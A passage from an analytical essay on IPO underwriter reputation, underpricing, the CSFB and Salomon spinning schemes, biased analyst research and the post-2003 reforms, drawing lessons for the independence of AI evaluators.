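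The study also provides little evidence about the mistake that matters most for certification, the false pass. The closest equivalent in an IPO is a price that is too high, because it hurts the buyers. Nearly all of the 24 banks had priced shares too low, so any punishment came from the companies whose shares they had sold too cheaply. The exceptions did fare badly, but there were only two of them. Laidlaw, Adams & Peck, whose issues fell by an average of 7 per cent on the first day, lost half its market share, and John Muir & Co. closed.

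Nanda and Yun (1997), in *Reputation and Financial Intermediation*, found that banks' own market value fell when they mispriced IPOs. Market value measures the damage in dollars, and investors can react at once, whereas market share takes months or years to change. The method works only for banks with publicly traded shares, which leaves out Goldman Sachs, a partnership until 1999. A fall in a bank's value may also combine damage to its reputation with immediate losses, such as money spent propping up a failing issue.

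Dunbar tracked yearly changes in banks' market share between 1984 and 1995, separating established banks, those with more than 1.5 per cent of the market, from the rest. For each extra percentage point of unexplained first-day gain, an established bank lost about 0.17 percentage points more market share the next year than a smaller bank did. Smaller banks showed no clear penalty. This fits the idea that the risk of losing a good reputation disciplines only firms that already have one.

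In Dunbar's study, however, established banks handling issues of less than $10 million gained business when the shares they sold rose more on the first day of trading, which suggests that in this part of the market pleasing investors mattered more than pleasing issuers. Overpricing cost banks business only in years when many companies were going public. This fits poorly with the model of Bolton and colleagues, in which booms make investors less careful and certifiers more likely to exaggerate. Dunbar's variables together explained only about a tenth of the changes in market share. By far the best predictor of a bank's business the following year was how highly investors rated its research analysts, who publish forecasts and recommendations on companies' shares.

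Issuers choose their underwriters, so a bank's market share can rise either because investors trust it or because issuers find it agreeable. If developers chose their AI evaluators, a growing list of clients could likewise mean either that the public trusted an evaluator or that developers found it easy to work with.

### Smaller discounts in the 1980s

If investors trusted prestigious banks more, those banks' issues should have been less underpriced, and in the 1980s they were. *Why do firms switch underwriters?* (Krigman, Shaw and Womack, 2001) reports Roni Michaely and Wayne Shaw's finding that banks with more capital underpriced less between 1984 and 1988. Using capital as the measure fits the idea of reputation as a bond, since a bank with more capital has more to lose. Carter and colleagues also found that prestigious banks' issues were less underpriced, and that these issues performed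 better over the following three years. The three-year result is stronger evidence that the banks had chosen sound companies, because a first-day price reflects only what investors believed at the time.

In Loughran and Ritter's data on nearly 2,000 IPOs in the 1980s, shares sold by banks ranked 8 or higher rose by an average of 5.1 per cent on the first day, compared with 9.1 per cent for shares sold by other banks. For a company raising $20 million, that gap would be worth about $800,000.

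But the companies were different too. The typical client of a prestigious bank was nine years old and had annual sales of $80 million, compared with six years and about $21 million for other banks' clients. Investors could see without a bank's help that the older, larger company was safer. Carter and Manaster attribute the smaller discounts largely to the choice of clients. Prestigious banks take on less risky companies, which investors have less to gain from researching. Uninformed investors therefore compete against fewer well-informed ones and need a smaller discount to compensate them.

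A bank's choice of clients can itself be a kind of certification. If the bank rejects some companies because of what it finds in their accounts, investors learn something from its choice that they could not have learned for themselves. But its name adds nothing to what investors can already see if it chooses clients for being large and old. The average discount on its clients' shares would be smaller in either case. Similarly, an AI evaluator that worked only with careful developers would have a good record even if its tests were useless.

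### The pattern reverses in the 1990s

The average first-day gain rose from 7 per cent in the 1980s to 15 per cent between 1990 and 1998, and to 65 per cent during the internet bubble of 1999 and 2000. It rose most at the prestigious banks, which began to underprice more than their rivals. Loughran and Ritter compared prestigious banks with the others in each period, first directly and then after adjusting for differences between the companies, such as size, age and industry. The last column of the table shows the gap after they also tried to correct for how companies and banks choose each other.

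| Period | Average first-day gain, all IPOs | Prestigious banks | Other banks | Gap after adjusting for the company | Gap after correcting for choice of bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% | −1.8 points | +1.0 points |
| 1990–1998 | 14.8% | 15.9% | 12.9% | +3.3 points | +3.8 points |
| 1999–2000 | 65.0% | 71.9% | 35.1% | +21.2 points | +23.9 points |

Adjusting for differences between the companies removed more than half of the four-point advantage of the 1980s. After the correction for choice of bank, the estimate was +1.0 points, with a margin of error from roughly −1 to +3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that a prestigious name reduced the discount is therefore weak even for the decade that seems to support it best.

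To make this correction, Loughran and Ritter predicted from each company's characteristics whether it would have a prestigious bank, and used the prediction in place of its actual bank. This works only if some of those characteristics influence the choice of bank without directly affecting the first-day gain. One of them was backing from venture capitalists, who invest in young companies. In the 1980s, such backing had almost no relation to first-day gains after the other adjustments, so the method is reasonable for that decade. But during the bubble, companies with venture capital rose by 21 points more than others, which makes the corrected figure for those years much less reliable.

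The reversal itself is harder to explain away, because the same banks changed their behaviour. Shares sold by Goldman Sachs rose by an average of 5 per cent on the first day in the 1980s, 24 per cent between 1990 and 1998, and almost 100 per cent during the bubble. The prestigious banks' share of IPOs also rose, from 44 per cent in the 1980s to about 80 per cent in the bubble. They should have lost business if issuers had still been punishing banks for selling shares too cheaply.

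They also lowered their standards. The typical company they took public during the bubble had annual sales of only $17 million and was losing money. This fits Chemmanur and Fulghieri's warning about admired banks, although almost every bank was selling shares in young internet companies at the time.

Investors who kept severely underpriced shares could still lose money. Nineteen companies more than quadrupled in price on their first day during the bubble. By the end of 2002, their shares had fallen by an average of 95 per cent from their first-day closing price and were 74 per cent below the offer price. A first-day gain shows how the bank's offer price compared with what investors would pay that day, and in 1999 they would pay extremely high prices.

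### Why issuers stopped minding

The greater riskiness of the companies going public may explain part of the rise in underpricing. Many more of them were technology companies, and the typical valuation at the offer price rose from less than twice annual sales in the 1980s to 26 times sales in the bubble. Loughran and Ritter accept that uncertainty about these valuations played some part. But technology shares had risen by only 10 per cent on their first day in the 1980s, so a larger number of them could not by itself have pushed the average first-day rise to 65 per cent.

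Alexander Ljungqvist and William Wilhelm suggested that chief executives bargained less hard because they owned a smaller percentage of their companies. Loughran and Ritter replied that the percentages had fallen but the companies had become far more valuable. They estimated that the typical chief executive's stake was worth about $9 million in 1996 and $22 million in 2000, so executives stood to lose more from a low price than before.

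Banks had reasons to underprice shares. In December 1999, Credit Suisse First Boston sold shares in VA Linux, a computer company, at $30 each and earned a fee of $2.10 a share. The shares closed that day at $239.25. Some investors who received shares in such issues gave the bank as much as 65 per cent of their profits through inflated commissions on other trades. An investor who returned half of the profit on VA Linux would have paid the bank more than $104 a share, about 50 times its official fee.

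That explains what the banks wanted, but not why companies kept hiring them. Krigman and colleagues studied 578 companies that went public between 1993 and 1995 and sold more shares within three years. Of these, 180 changed their main bank for the later sale. The companies that switched had been underpriced less than those that stayed, the opposite of what we would expect if they were punishing banks for underpricing.

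Krigman and colleagues also asked executives why they had switched banks. Two-thirds said they had been reasonably or extremely pleased with their first bank, and only about 15 per cent said they left mainly because they were dissatisfied with the IPO. Research coverage was among the top three reasons for 88 per cent of the executives, while fees mattered least. They wanted well-known analysts to write about their companies, and many moved to a more prestigious bank once they could get one.

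These results do not prove that executives were indifferent to underpricing. The companies that stayed with their banks had generally raised more than the preliminary price range led them to expect, so they may have been too pleased to notice how much more they could have raised. The sample also includes only companies that returned to raise more money, about 28 per cent of those that went public in these years. A company whose IPO went badly may never have had the chance to change banks.

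Loughran and Ritter describe an executive choosing a bank as someone who wants to maximise

*a* × (money raised in the IPO) + *b* × (money from later share sales) + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (side payments).

The weights *a* and *b* show how much the executive cares about each. The reputation studies of the 1980s in effect assumed that *a* was close to 1, so that a bank known for selling shares cheaply would lose clients. Loughran and Ritter argue that *a* fell in the 1990s as executives put more weight on later sales. A favourable report from a famous analyst could raise the price in those sales, and only about five analysts in each industry had that standing. A company that wanted one of them had few banks to choose from, however many were competing for its business. Loughran and Ritter cite work by Gerard Hoberg showing that banks with more market power underprice more.

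Their statistics support this account only indirectly. They used a bank's prestige as a sign that analysts and side payments were likely to be present, and measured neither. When they allowed the effect of prestige to differ between periods, the unexplained rise in underpricing between the 1980s and the bubble fell from 33 points to 7. This suggests that the rise was concentrated at prestigious banks, but it doesn't show what those banks did to cause it.

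Analyst coverage alone doesn't seem enough to explain the underpricing. During the bubble, the average company gave up $85 million by selling its shares below the first day's closing price, which Loughran and Ritter consider far too much to pay for research. It is also unclear why a company would pay in cheap shares rather than a higher fee. They point to spinning, in which a bank gives the executives who hired it shares in another company's underpriced IPO. Passing them part of its fee would have been harder to do unnoticed.

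## Documents on spinning: how underwriters won over the executives who hired them

Researchers could tell from share prices that companies had stopped leaving banks that sold their shares too cheaply, but not what the banks were giving the executives who decided whether to switch. Much of this came out after the internet bubble, when regulators and prosecutors obtained the banks' e-mails, sales brochures and account lists.

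Spinning was several years old by then. In 1997 The Wall Street Journal reported that the bank Robertson Stephens had given shares in the IPO of the film studio Pixar to the chief executive of GT Interactive Software, which was planning its own IPO. Griffith (2004), in *Spinning and Underpricing*, explains how such allocations differed from a bank's ordinary sales to individuals. The bank picked people for their power and influence, and it let them resell at once, which it normally discouraged. Recipients often resold, or "spun", the shares within days, which gave the practice its name.

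### The "Friend of Frank" accounts

The best-documented scheme belonged to the technology group at Credit Suisse First Boston (CSFB), which Frank Quattrone ran from mid-1998. He came from Deutsche Morgan Grenfell with almost his whole staff. *The Economic Consequences of IPO Spinning* (Liu and Ritter, 2009) reports that CSFB rented their old offices, so they kept the same desks. At CSFB, Quattrone oversaw the bankers who competed for IPOs, the analysts who published research on the same companies and the brokers who handled executives' personal accounts.

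NASD's 2003 settlement with CSFB, the *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent*, describes how the accounts worked. NASD was then the American securities industry's own regulator, and CSFB signed the letter without admitting or denying the findings.

The group mentioned the accounts in its sales brochures for companies choosing a bank, but executives could open one only after their company had hired CSFB. The group then selected the executives it considered "strategic", which its head of brokerage defined as senior decision makers who could influence their company's choice of bank. The group ranked them by that influence from 1 to 4, and gave 1,200 shares in an IPO to an executive ranked 1 and 300 to one ranked 4.

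CSFB normally judged brokerage customers by how much they had to invest and how much they traded, but for these accounts it looked mainly at the executive's job. The minimum deposit was $100,000 at first and $250,000 later, and the maximum was $250,000. Executives could hold only shares from CSFB's own IPOs in them, so the group turned away millions of dollars for other investments that a broker who simply wanted rich customers would have accepted.

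CSFB's brokers also decided when to sell. In the VA Linux IPO, they put 92,000 shares at $30 each into 110 accounts. Within a day they had sold 41,400 of them for a profit of almost $6.4 million, or about $155 a share. At that rate, an executive with 1,200 shares would have made about $186,000.

Each month the group sent the executives an unofficial report on their gains, and one showed a return of more than 3,800 per cent in less than two years. NASD concluded that the reports were meant to make sure the executives knew how much money CSFB was making for them. The group also looked for ways to reduce or end the allocations of people who had left their companies. The number of accounts peaked at about 285 in 2000. In 1999 Quattrone asked for 4 to 5 per cent of the shares in CSFB's IPOs for his group, up from 2 to 3 per cent, according to CNN/Money's *CSFB IPO accounts questioned* (2002).

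The settlement lists five accounts as examples, with the fees that each executive's company paid to CSFB.

| Company | Executive | Gain in the account | Company's fees to CSFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone.com | Chairman and chief executive | $1,285,000 | $80,720,000 |
| El Sitio | Co-founder | $1,015,000 | $4,911,000 |
| Next Level Communications | Chief financial officer | $710,000 | $9,860,000 |
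| Egreetings | Chief financial officer | $585,000 | $4,678,000 |
| iPrint.com | Chief executive | $353,000 | $1,297,000 |

These executives had had their accounts for 12 to 17 months. NASD chose the examples to show how large the gains could be, so they are probably not typical.

Other banks had similar arrangements. At Salomon Smith Barney, two stockbrokers handled the executives' accounts. An internal auditor wrote in 1997 that most of the private wealth group's clients had come through investment banking, and that looking after them helped bring in more banking business. Bernie Ebbers, chief executive of the telephone company WorldCom, received shares in 21 IPOs from Salomon between 1996 and 2001. His first-day profits were $5.6 million, about a twentieth of the $115 million in fees that WorldCom paid the bank over the same period.

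None of this proves that any executive promised business in return. NASD found that CSFB had a "belief and expectation" that executives would steer work to it, which is weaker than an agreement. But the bank could stop the allocations at any time, so it hardly needed an agreement.

### What happened to the price

Liu and Ritter tested whether these gifts changed what companies did. They collected 196 IPOs from 1996 to 2000 in which Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, CSFB or Salomon had allocated the shares. At 56 of the companies, executives had received shares in other IPOs from the same bank, and Liu and Ritter could name 146 of these officers and directors.

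For the first two banks, their main source was a spreadsheet of 205 account holders that prosecutors had used at Quattrone's trial for obstructing justice, and they added names from a list in the San Jose Mercury News. For Salomon, they used a freedom-of-information request to get records of who had received shares in 48 IPOs, and matched the names against the companies' prospectuses.

Liu and Ritter kept to these banks because press reports tend to pick out famous executives at famous companies. Griffith's article shows how much this can affect the results. Lacking better data, he compiled a list of 11 companies from press and official reports, and warned readers not to draw firm conclusions from it. Those companies' shares rose by an average of 159 per cent on the first day, compared with 107 per cent for companies with spun executives in Liu and Ritter's more systematic data for 1999 and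 2000.

Over the whole period, shares in the 56 companies rose by an average of 87 per cent on the first day, compared with 42 per cent for the other 140. But the 56 were younger and smaller, and 95 per cent of them were technology companies, compared with 66 per cent of the others. After adjusting for these and other differences, Liu and Ritter found that spinning was associated with a first-day rise 23 percentage points higher, or, to use their example, 43 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

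The estimate is imprecise, with an error range of about zero to 45 points. For 1996 to 1998, before prices became extreme, the estimated gap was smaller but more certain, at 17 points with an error range of about 5 to 30.

Liu and Ritter converted the gap into dollars by working out what each company's offer price would have been with 23 points less underpricing. Suppose a company sold 6 million shares at $16 and they closed the first day at $24, a rise of 50 per cent. If the rise to $24 had been only 27 per cent, the offer price would have been about $18.85, and the company would have raised another $17 million. Liu and Ritter's average for the 56 companies was also $17 million. A company's executives together gained about $1.3 million on the first day of the IPOs they were let into, less than 8 per cent of what the company gave up. The $17 million average is as uncertain as the 23-point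 estimate it depends on.

Liu and Ritter don't think the gifts were an apology for large first-day gains, because the bank generally promised the accounts when a company was choosing its underwriter, before anyone knew the first-day price. The spreadsheet includes executives of three companies that never went public, and shares in several of the companies with spun executives fell on their first day.

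Banks may also have spun executives at the companies they already expected to be most sought-after, which might have been severely underpriced anyway. This is harder to rule out. To deal with it, Liu and Ritter predicted which executives a bank would spin from facts they thought had no direct link to underpricing, such as whether the company was in the same state as the bank's spinning desk and whether it seemed to have backdated its executives' stock options. The gap was still 23 points. But for CSFB and Deutsche Morgan Grenfell that state was California, and being a Californian technology company in 1999 may well have affected the first-day price directly. A statistical test did not detect any such effect, although 196 IPOs are few for a test of this kind.

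Liu and Ritter's data also omit about 80 people who opened accounts after March 2000 and lived outside Silicon Valley. Some of these people's companies may be in the comparison group, which probably makes the gap look too small.

Even if the estimate is right, spinning explains only a small part of the underpricing during the bubble. Liu and Ritter guess that banks spun executives at about 30 per cent of the companies that went public in 1999 and 2000. Using a larger sample, they estimate that underpricing was about 28 points higher at companies with spun executives than at the rest, so spinning would account for 8 points of the 65 per cent average. They attribute another 4 points to companies' desire for coverage by famous analysts, which leaves more than 50 points for other causes.

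### Why executives took a bad bargain

Liu and Ritter start from Loughran and Ritter's formula, in which executives weigh the proceeds from the IPO, the proceeds from later sales, and side payments to themselves. An executive who wants side payments has a reason to seek out a bank known for underpricing IPOs, because each underpriced IPO it handles provides valuable shares it can give away.

Liu and Ritter cite a survey of 336 finance chiefs who had tried to take their companies public between 2000 and 2002. Only 8.5 per cent said that a bank's reputation for spinning was important in choosing it. The true figure may be higher, since few people would admit this in a survey.

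The executives who received shares seem to have lost more than they gained. They owned an average of 23 per cent of their company between them, so they bore about $3.9 million of a $17 million loss and got $1.3 million back. To explain why they accepted, Liu and Ritter suggest that people mind missing a gain less than losing money they already have, and that executives may never have known how much more their company could have raised. Much of the executives' wealth was also in shares they could not yet sell, so cash was attractive.

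The bargain is less puzzling when we look at individuals. The 14 chief financial officers in the CSFB data gained about $613,000 each on average, while one who owned 1 per cent of the company would have borne only $170,000 of a $17 million loss. A founder with a fifth of the shares would have borne $3.4 million, so psychological explanations have to explain more of a founder's willingness to accept the bargain.

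Liu and Ritter estimate that spinning at the 56 companies earned the three banks about $262 million before the later fines, or $4.7 million per IPO. After talking to senior bankers, they assumed that 35 per cent of the money companies gave up came back to the banks as inflated commissions from the investors who received the cheap shares. The 35 per cent is a guess, but with their other figures, the banks would have profited as long as they got back more than about 5 per cent.

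Spinning also seems to have kept clients loyal. By the end of 2001, 54 of the 196 companies had sold more shares. Only one of the 18 with spun executives (6 per cent) had changed its main bank, compared with 11 of the other 36 (31 per cent). This is the most direct evidence that the gifts worked, but the numbers are small. If one more of the 18 had changed banks, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. For other kinds of business, mostly mergers and acquisitions, 53 per cent of companies with spun executives used a different bank, compared with 63 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

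Liu and Ritter's estimates imply that the banks made far more from underpricing than from loyalty. The extra business they won on companies' first later share sales added only $16.5 million in profit, compared with $333 million in commissions from underpricing. The loyalty figure is too low because it leaves out all business after those sales, but the gap is very large. If this is right, the main benefit a bank got from its gifts was an executive who did not argue about the price.

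### Flattering research and returned commissions

Spinning was one of several ways banks abused IPOs in these years. In some of the others, clients pressured the banks instead.

CSFB's analysts were supposed to give investors an honest opinion of companies' shares. But a senior analyst in the technology group might have a salary of $100,000 to $250,000 and a bonus of $5 million to $10 million, and the bonus depended partly on how much banking business the analyst had helped to bring in. The Maine Office of Securities' *Consent Order*, another 2003 settlement in which CSFB neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes how this pay affected the research.

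When CSFB competed for the IPO of Numerical Technologies, its brochure contained the words "Easy Decision…Strong Buy". After the IPO, the analyst planned to give the shares the lower rating of "buy". The company complained to a CSFB banker, and the analyst raised the rating against his better judgment. CSFB had earned more than $5.4 million from the IPO. Another client, Gemstar, told the bank it would get no work on a planned share sale unless it first published research on Gemstar.

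The bank could also make threats. When the wireless company Aether offered CSFB a minor role in a share sale, Quattrone told his staff to get the leading role or stop covering the company.

In 2001, one analyst complained to his boss about the "unwritten rules" he had learned. The first was to say nothing about a client if he couldn't say something positive. He had wanted to lower his rating of the software company Synopsys, but kept it at "strong buy" because the bankers hoped to do business with it. Another recommended what colleagues called the "Agilent Two-Step", after a technology company that CSFB had helped take public. The analyst kept the published rating at "buy" but told important clients in conversation what he really thought. Ordinary investors, who saw only the rating, were worse off than if there had been no rating.

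The Maine Office of Securities found that two analysts who covered the energy company NewPower had owned stakes in it without disclosing them. CSFB also failed to mention its own stake in four of its 18 reports on the company, all of which recommended buying.

The banks also traded IPO shares for the inflated commissions that made underpricing profitable. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against CSFB, more than 100 customers handed back at least 33 per cent of their gains through these commissions. CSFB paid $100 million to settle the case and a related one from NASD (SEC 2002). Spinning therefore cost the banks the commissions they could have received for the shares that went to executives.

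In a related practice called laddering, a bank gives IPO shares to customers who agree to buy more once trading begins, which pushes up the early price. Liu and Ritter mention laddering only in passing, but some of the first-day gains may have come from an artificially high closing price rather than a low offer price.

### What the documents leave out

The banks' internal documents are good evidence of what they were trying to do, because the people who ranked executives by influence were writing for their colleagues, not for a court. The documents also describe a system of brochures, rankings and monthly reports, which makes it hard to dismiss spinning as the work of a few careless brokers. More influential executives received more. Chief executives made an average of $520,000 on the first day, and other officers and directors made $360,000. Personal wealth doesn't explain why more influential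 executives received more at CSFB, where all account holders with the same ranking received the same number of shares.

The records are much weaker evidence that any particular person did wrong. NASD (2003) charged Quattrone with spinning, arguing that the executives' profits were "tantamount to giving them cash gifts". It later withdrew the charges for procedural reasons (Los Angeles Times, *NASD Drops Quattrone Charges*). By then the SEC had overturned NASD's lifetime ban on him, and a federal appeals court had thrown out his conviction for obstructing justice. Quattrone maintained that he had always followed the rules. CSFB settled, so no court tested the findings against the bank either.

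The records also don't show how common spinning was. Liu and Ritter had good lists for three banks because investigators had pursued those banks or their employees. Official documents and testimony to Congress suggest that Goldman Sachs, Piper Jaffray and others also spun, but don't show how often. Liu and Ritter could only infer the overall rate from the underpricing of other banks' IPOs, which was 6 points higher than at the unspun companies in their sample, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Their figure of 30 per cent for the bubble years comes from the same kind of comparison.

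The study also cannot show how many IPOs the accounts won. All 196 companies in it had already hired one of the three banks, so it leaves out executives who heard about the accounts and chose another bank. The evidence that spinning affected the choice of bank comes from the 54 later share sales.

### Who bribed whom

Griffith argues that the executives' gains ultimately came from their own company, and that the bank was only an intermediary. The company sold its shares too cheaply, which gave the bank something valuable to distribute. The bank gave most of those shares to customers who would reward it, and used shares from other companies' IPOs to keep the company's executives happy. Those who already owned shares before the IPO lost money, because the company had to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

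Griffith compares a spun executive to an agent who takes a secret commission from the other side in a negotiation. Courts have treated such commissions as bribes. He is less sure of another legal argument, that the chance to buy the IPO shares belonged to the executive's company, because a software company, for example, is not in the business of investing in IPOs.

A Delaware judge, William Chandler, accepted both arguments as grounds for a lawsuit against executives and directors of the online marketplace eBay. Its shareholders alleged that Goldman Sachs had let Meg Whitman, the chief executive, into more than 100 IPOs, and two founders and another director into at least 140 between them. The defendants said these were ordinary investments for wealthy people, and risky ones. Chandler (2004), in *In re eBay, Inc. Shareholders Litigation*, replied that eBay, which already had more than $550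 million invested in securities, had never had the chance to turn them down as too risky. He thought one could realistically see the allocations as a "commercial discount or rebate" on Goldman's services, which would mean the money belonged to eBay.

Chandler was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so he had to assume the allegations were true. The parties settled before trial. The four insiders paid eBay $3 million and Goldman paid $395,000, according to GlobeNewswire's *Settlement Announced in eBay Derivative Action* (2005).

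In spinning, the certifier bribed the person who chose it, whereas in Strausz's model a producer bribes the certifier for a false certificate. Investors who bought shares in a spun company's IPO were not the direct victims and usually did very well on the first day, so spinning is poor evidence that underwriters gave false passes. The biased research is better evidence, because clients used the promise of business to get favourable opinions, and investors who believed those opinions lost money.

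Spinning damaged the discipline that Beatty and Ritter had described, in which companies leave a bank that prices their shares too low. Companies stopped leaving once their executives had a personal interest in staying. A bank could then attract more clients by becoming known for underpricing, so its growing market share would partly reflect what executives hoped to receive.

In the basic condition for honesty, *b* ≤ *q*(*V* + *L*), a client's bribe to a certifier raises *b*, the gain from a false pass. Spinning instead reduces *V*, the future income that the certifier would lose if the public stopped believing it, because some clients would keep hiring it anyway.

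A developer might offer an AI evaluator or its staff something valuable, such as a job or a stake in the company. Or an evaluator might do favours for the managers who choose the developer's evaluator, leaving the developer with a weaker evaluation than it could have had. The first seems more likely at present, since evaluators have nothing to give away that compares with shares in a sought-after IPO. But a rule that only stops the fee from depending on the verdict would prevent neither. Banks nearly always charged 7 per cent for a medium-sized IPO, and the favours went to individuals through their personal accounts.

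## Before and after the reforms of 2003

Regulators responded to spinning and biased research with fines, new rules and a few prosecutions. Underpricing was much lower afterwards. The reforms may have restored the value of an underwriter's reputation, but the end of the share bubble could also explain the drop, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects.

### What the regulators changed

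In April 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to the Global Settlement with the SEC, New York's attorney general and other regulators. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), they paid $487.5 million in penalties and gave up another $387.5 million. They also put $432.5 million towards independent research and $80 million towards educating investors. The total was about $1.4 billion, roughly 2 per cent of the $67 billion that companies had lost by selling their shares too cheaply in 1999 and 2000. A federal judge approved the settlement that October, the SEC announced, and two more banks joined in 2004.

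The settlement dealt mainly with research. Banks could no longer tie an analyst's pay directly to banking deals, and a chaperone had to monitor every communication between analysts and bankers. Two famous analysts, Jack Grubman and Henry Blodget, paid $15 million and $4 million, and the SEC and other regulators permanently barred them from the industry. But Ritter pointed out in his 2011 survey that banks could still reward analysts indirectly, because analysts known to bring in business can earn more in a competitive job market.

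The banks made only a voluntary promise to stop spinning, the practice of giving shares in sought-after IPOs to executives and directors of public companies. New York's attorney general brought cases against five telecoms executives who had received such shares, including Bernie Ebbers of WorldCom, and all five settled. Philip Anschutz, the founder of Qwest, agreed to pay $4.4 million to charities and educational institutions. Another Qwest executive, Marc Weisberg, pleaded guilty to wire fraud and received 60 days of house arrest and a $250,000 fine. Liu and Ritter call his case unusual because he had asked banks for shares and hidden this from colleagues who questioned him. His conviction was a weak warning to executives who simply accepted what a bank offered.

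A specific, binding ban took much longer. In August 2002 NASD proposed to forbid banks from giving IPO shares to executives on condition that they steer business to the bank. The rule would have been hard to enforce against a bank like CSFB, which could expect business in return without an explicit agreement. The final version came into force in 2011 under NASD's successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which had simplified and delayed the rule at the last moment (FINRA 2011).

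FINRA's *5131. New Issue Allocations and Distributions* removes most of the need to prove that a bank and an executive struck a bargain. A bank may not allocate IPO shares to an executive or director whose company is a client, has paid it for banking services in the past 12 months, or is likely to hire it in the next three months. The ban also covers people the executive supports financially. It applies to executives of larger private companies too, whom the voluntary promise had left out even though they were the ones about to choose a bank for an IPO. The rule also forbids banks from giving IPO shares in exchange for excessive commissions. The lead bank must tell the company which institutions ordered shares and which ones received them, so executives have less excuse for not knowing that the company could have charged more for its shares.

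The rule still has gaps. The ban on spinning doesn't cover start-ups below certain thresholds for income, assets and equity. A bank may also sell shares to an investment account if the executives concerned own no more than a quarter of the account. And a company may direct shares in its own IPO to anyone, as long as the bank plays no part in the choice.

The Global Settlement has ended. The banks still covered by it asked a court in June and December 2025 to lift the remaining restrictions, and the SEC announced in December that it agreed (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that analysts might become corrupt again. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied that FINRA's own rules now separate research from banking at more than 250 other firms as well.

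Cook also recalls that analysts at several banks covered by the settlement, and one at a bank outside it, improperly sought work on an IPO proposed in 2014. FINRA punished them all under its own rules, which Cook takes as evidence that the settlement had become unnecessary. The episode also shows that some analysts were still trying to win business for their bankers after more than a decade of enforced separation. Regulators never brought a later case under the settlement itself, but this could mean that the banks mostly obeyed it or that FINRA's rules were easier to use.

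### Prices fell before the settlement

Underpricing fell from an average of 65 per cent during the bubble to 12 per cent in 2001–2008. The yearly figures in Ritter (2026), *Initial Public Offerings*, make it hard to credit the settlement with this drop, because the average first-day gain had already fallen to 14.0 per cent in 2001 and 9.1 per cent in 2002. It rose slightly to 11.7 per cent in 2003, the year of the settlement.

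The most extreme gains had stopped even earlier. In 1999, 115 companies' shares doubled in price on their first day of trading, and 77 did in the first nine months of 2000. Only one did in the last three months of 2000, and none did in the next three years. Technology shares had started to collapse in March 2000, and by October 2002 the Nasdaq index, which contains many of them, had lost more than three-quarters of its value.

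Banks may have begun to behave better once they knew regulators were investigating, so the reforms could have had some effect before anyone signed them. But that would not explain what happened later. The table uses Ritter's data and splits the averages since 2001 at the introduction of the binding rule on spinning.

| Period | IPOs | Average first-day gain | Companies making a loss | Technology companies |
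|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 2,047 | 7.2% | 19% | 29% |
| 1990–1998 | 3,616 | 14.8% | 32% | 34% |
| 1999–2000 | 856 | 64.6% | 78% | 74% |
| 2001–2010 | 1,010 | 11.6% | 46% | 34% |
| 2011–2025 | 1,814 | 23.3% | 70% | 31% |

Underpricing doubled after 2010. The binding rule can't sensibly be blamed for that rise, nor the voluntary promise credited with the low figures of the 2000s, because share prices and the kinds of companies going public were changing at the same time. The average was already nearly 18 per cent between 2011 and 2019, higher than before the internet bubble, and it reached 41.6 per cent in 2020 and 32.1 per cent in 2021, when the IPO market was booming again. In 2025 it was 29.3 per cent, and companies gave up $13.1 billion.

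The drop in the number of technology companies going public explains only part of the decline after 2000, because average gains also fell within each group. The average gain on technology shares fell from 87 per cent in 1999 to 23 per cent in 2001, while the average for other companies fell from 17 to 10 per cent. Ritter's 2011 survey offers an explanation that fits both this fall and the later rise. When share prices are high, the owners of a company going public are richer than they expected to be, so they care less about getting the best price and more about the other things a bank offers. On this view, the abuses depended on the boom. Ritter also thinks the regulatory crackdown "muted" them. The two explanations are compatible, since a ban could end spinning without ending most underpricing.

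Companies also show little sign of having become tougher negotiators. When strong orders from investors lead a bank to set the offer price above its original range, everyone involved knows the shares are popular. Yet shares priced this way rose on their first day by an average of 31 per cent between 1990 and 1998, 38 per cent between 2001 and 2019, and 51 per cent between 2020 and 2025. According to Ritter's 2011 survey, the banks that underpriced most had gained market share over time. Beatty and Ritter had found the opposite for the early 1980s, when companies seemed to punish such banks by leaving them.

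### What a prestigious name predicted afterwards

If the reforms had rebuilt the banks' reputations, prestigious banks should have needed smaller discounts, as they seemed to in the 1980s, and the companies they took public should have done better in later years. Ritter's figures for 2012 to 2021, which allow a rough check, group IPOs by the bank named first on the prospectus and follow the shares for up to three years from the end of the first trading day. The last column compares each company with another of similar size and a similar ratio of price to accounting value.

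| Lead bank | IPOs | Average first-day gain | Three-year return compared with the market | Three-year return compared with a similar company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 busiest banks | 1,221 | 23.1% | −15 points | −9 points |
| Other banks ranked 6 or above | 118 | 11.1% | −25 points | −13 points |
| Banks ranked below 6 | 140 | 38.2% | −74 points | −37 points |

The small discounts did not return. IPOs handled by the busiest banks rose about twice as much on the first day as those handled by the other reasonably well-ranked banks. The gap was similar among companies backed by venture capital, where the average first-day rise was 30.8 per cent for the five busiest banks and 13.0 per cent for the middle group.

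A bank's name helped somewhat in predicting how the companies it took public would perform, mainly when the bank was among the lowest-ranked. Investors who bought shares in those banks' offerings at the end of the first day of trading did very badly. Among higher-ranked banks, the name was much less useful. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs are both as prestigious as any bank, but companies taken public by Morgan Stanley beat similar companies by 6.5 percentage points over three years, while those taken public by Goldman Sachs trailed by 22.8. Ritter gives no margins of error, and three-year returns on new shares vary so much that part of this difference is probably luck.

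Ribeiro's *Underwriter reputation* found much the same pattern over a longer period, from 1980 to 2011. Shares sold by banks with better reputations tended to rise more on the first day, except in the 1980s, when they tended to rise less. They also tended to underperform the market by less afterwards. The companies these banks sold shares in seem to have been somewhat better both before and after the reforms, which suggests that the banks were choosing or attracting better clients throughout. This pattern gives no reason to think that the reforms improved the banks' judgment.

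### The same banks and mortgage securities

Banks also put their names to mortgage securities, which entitle investors to a share of the repayments on many home loans. Sales boomed in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, soon after the largest banks signed the Global Settlement. These securities are a useful test of reputation because they were far harder for investors to judge than shares in an ordinary company.

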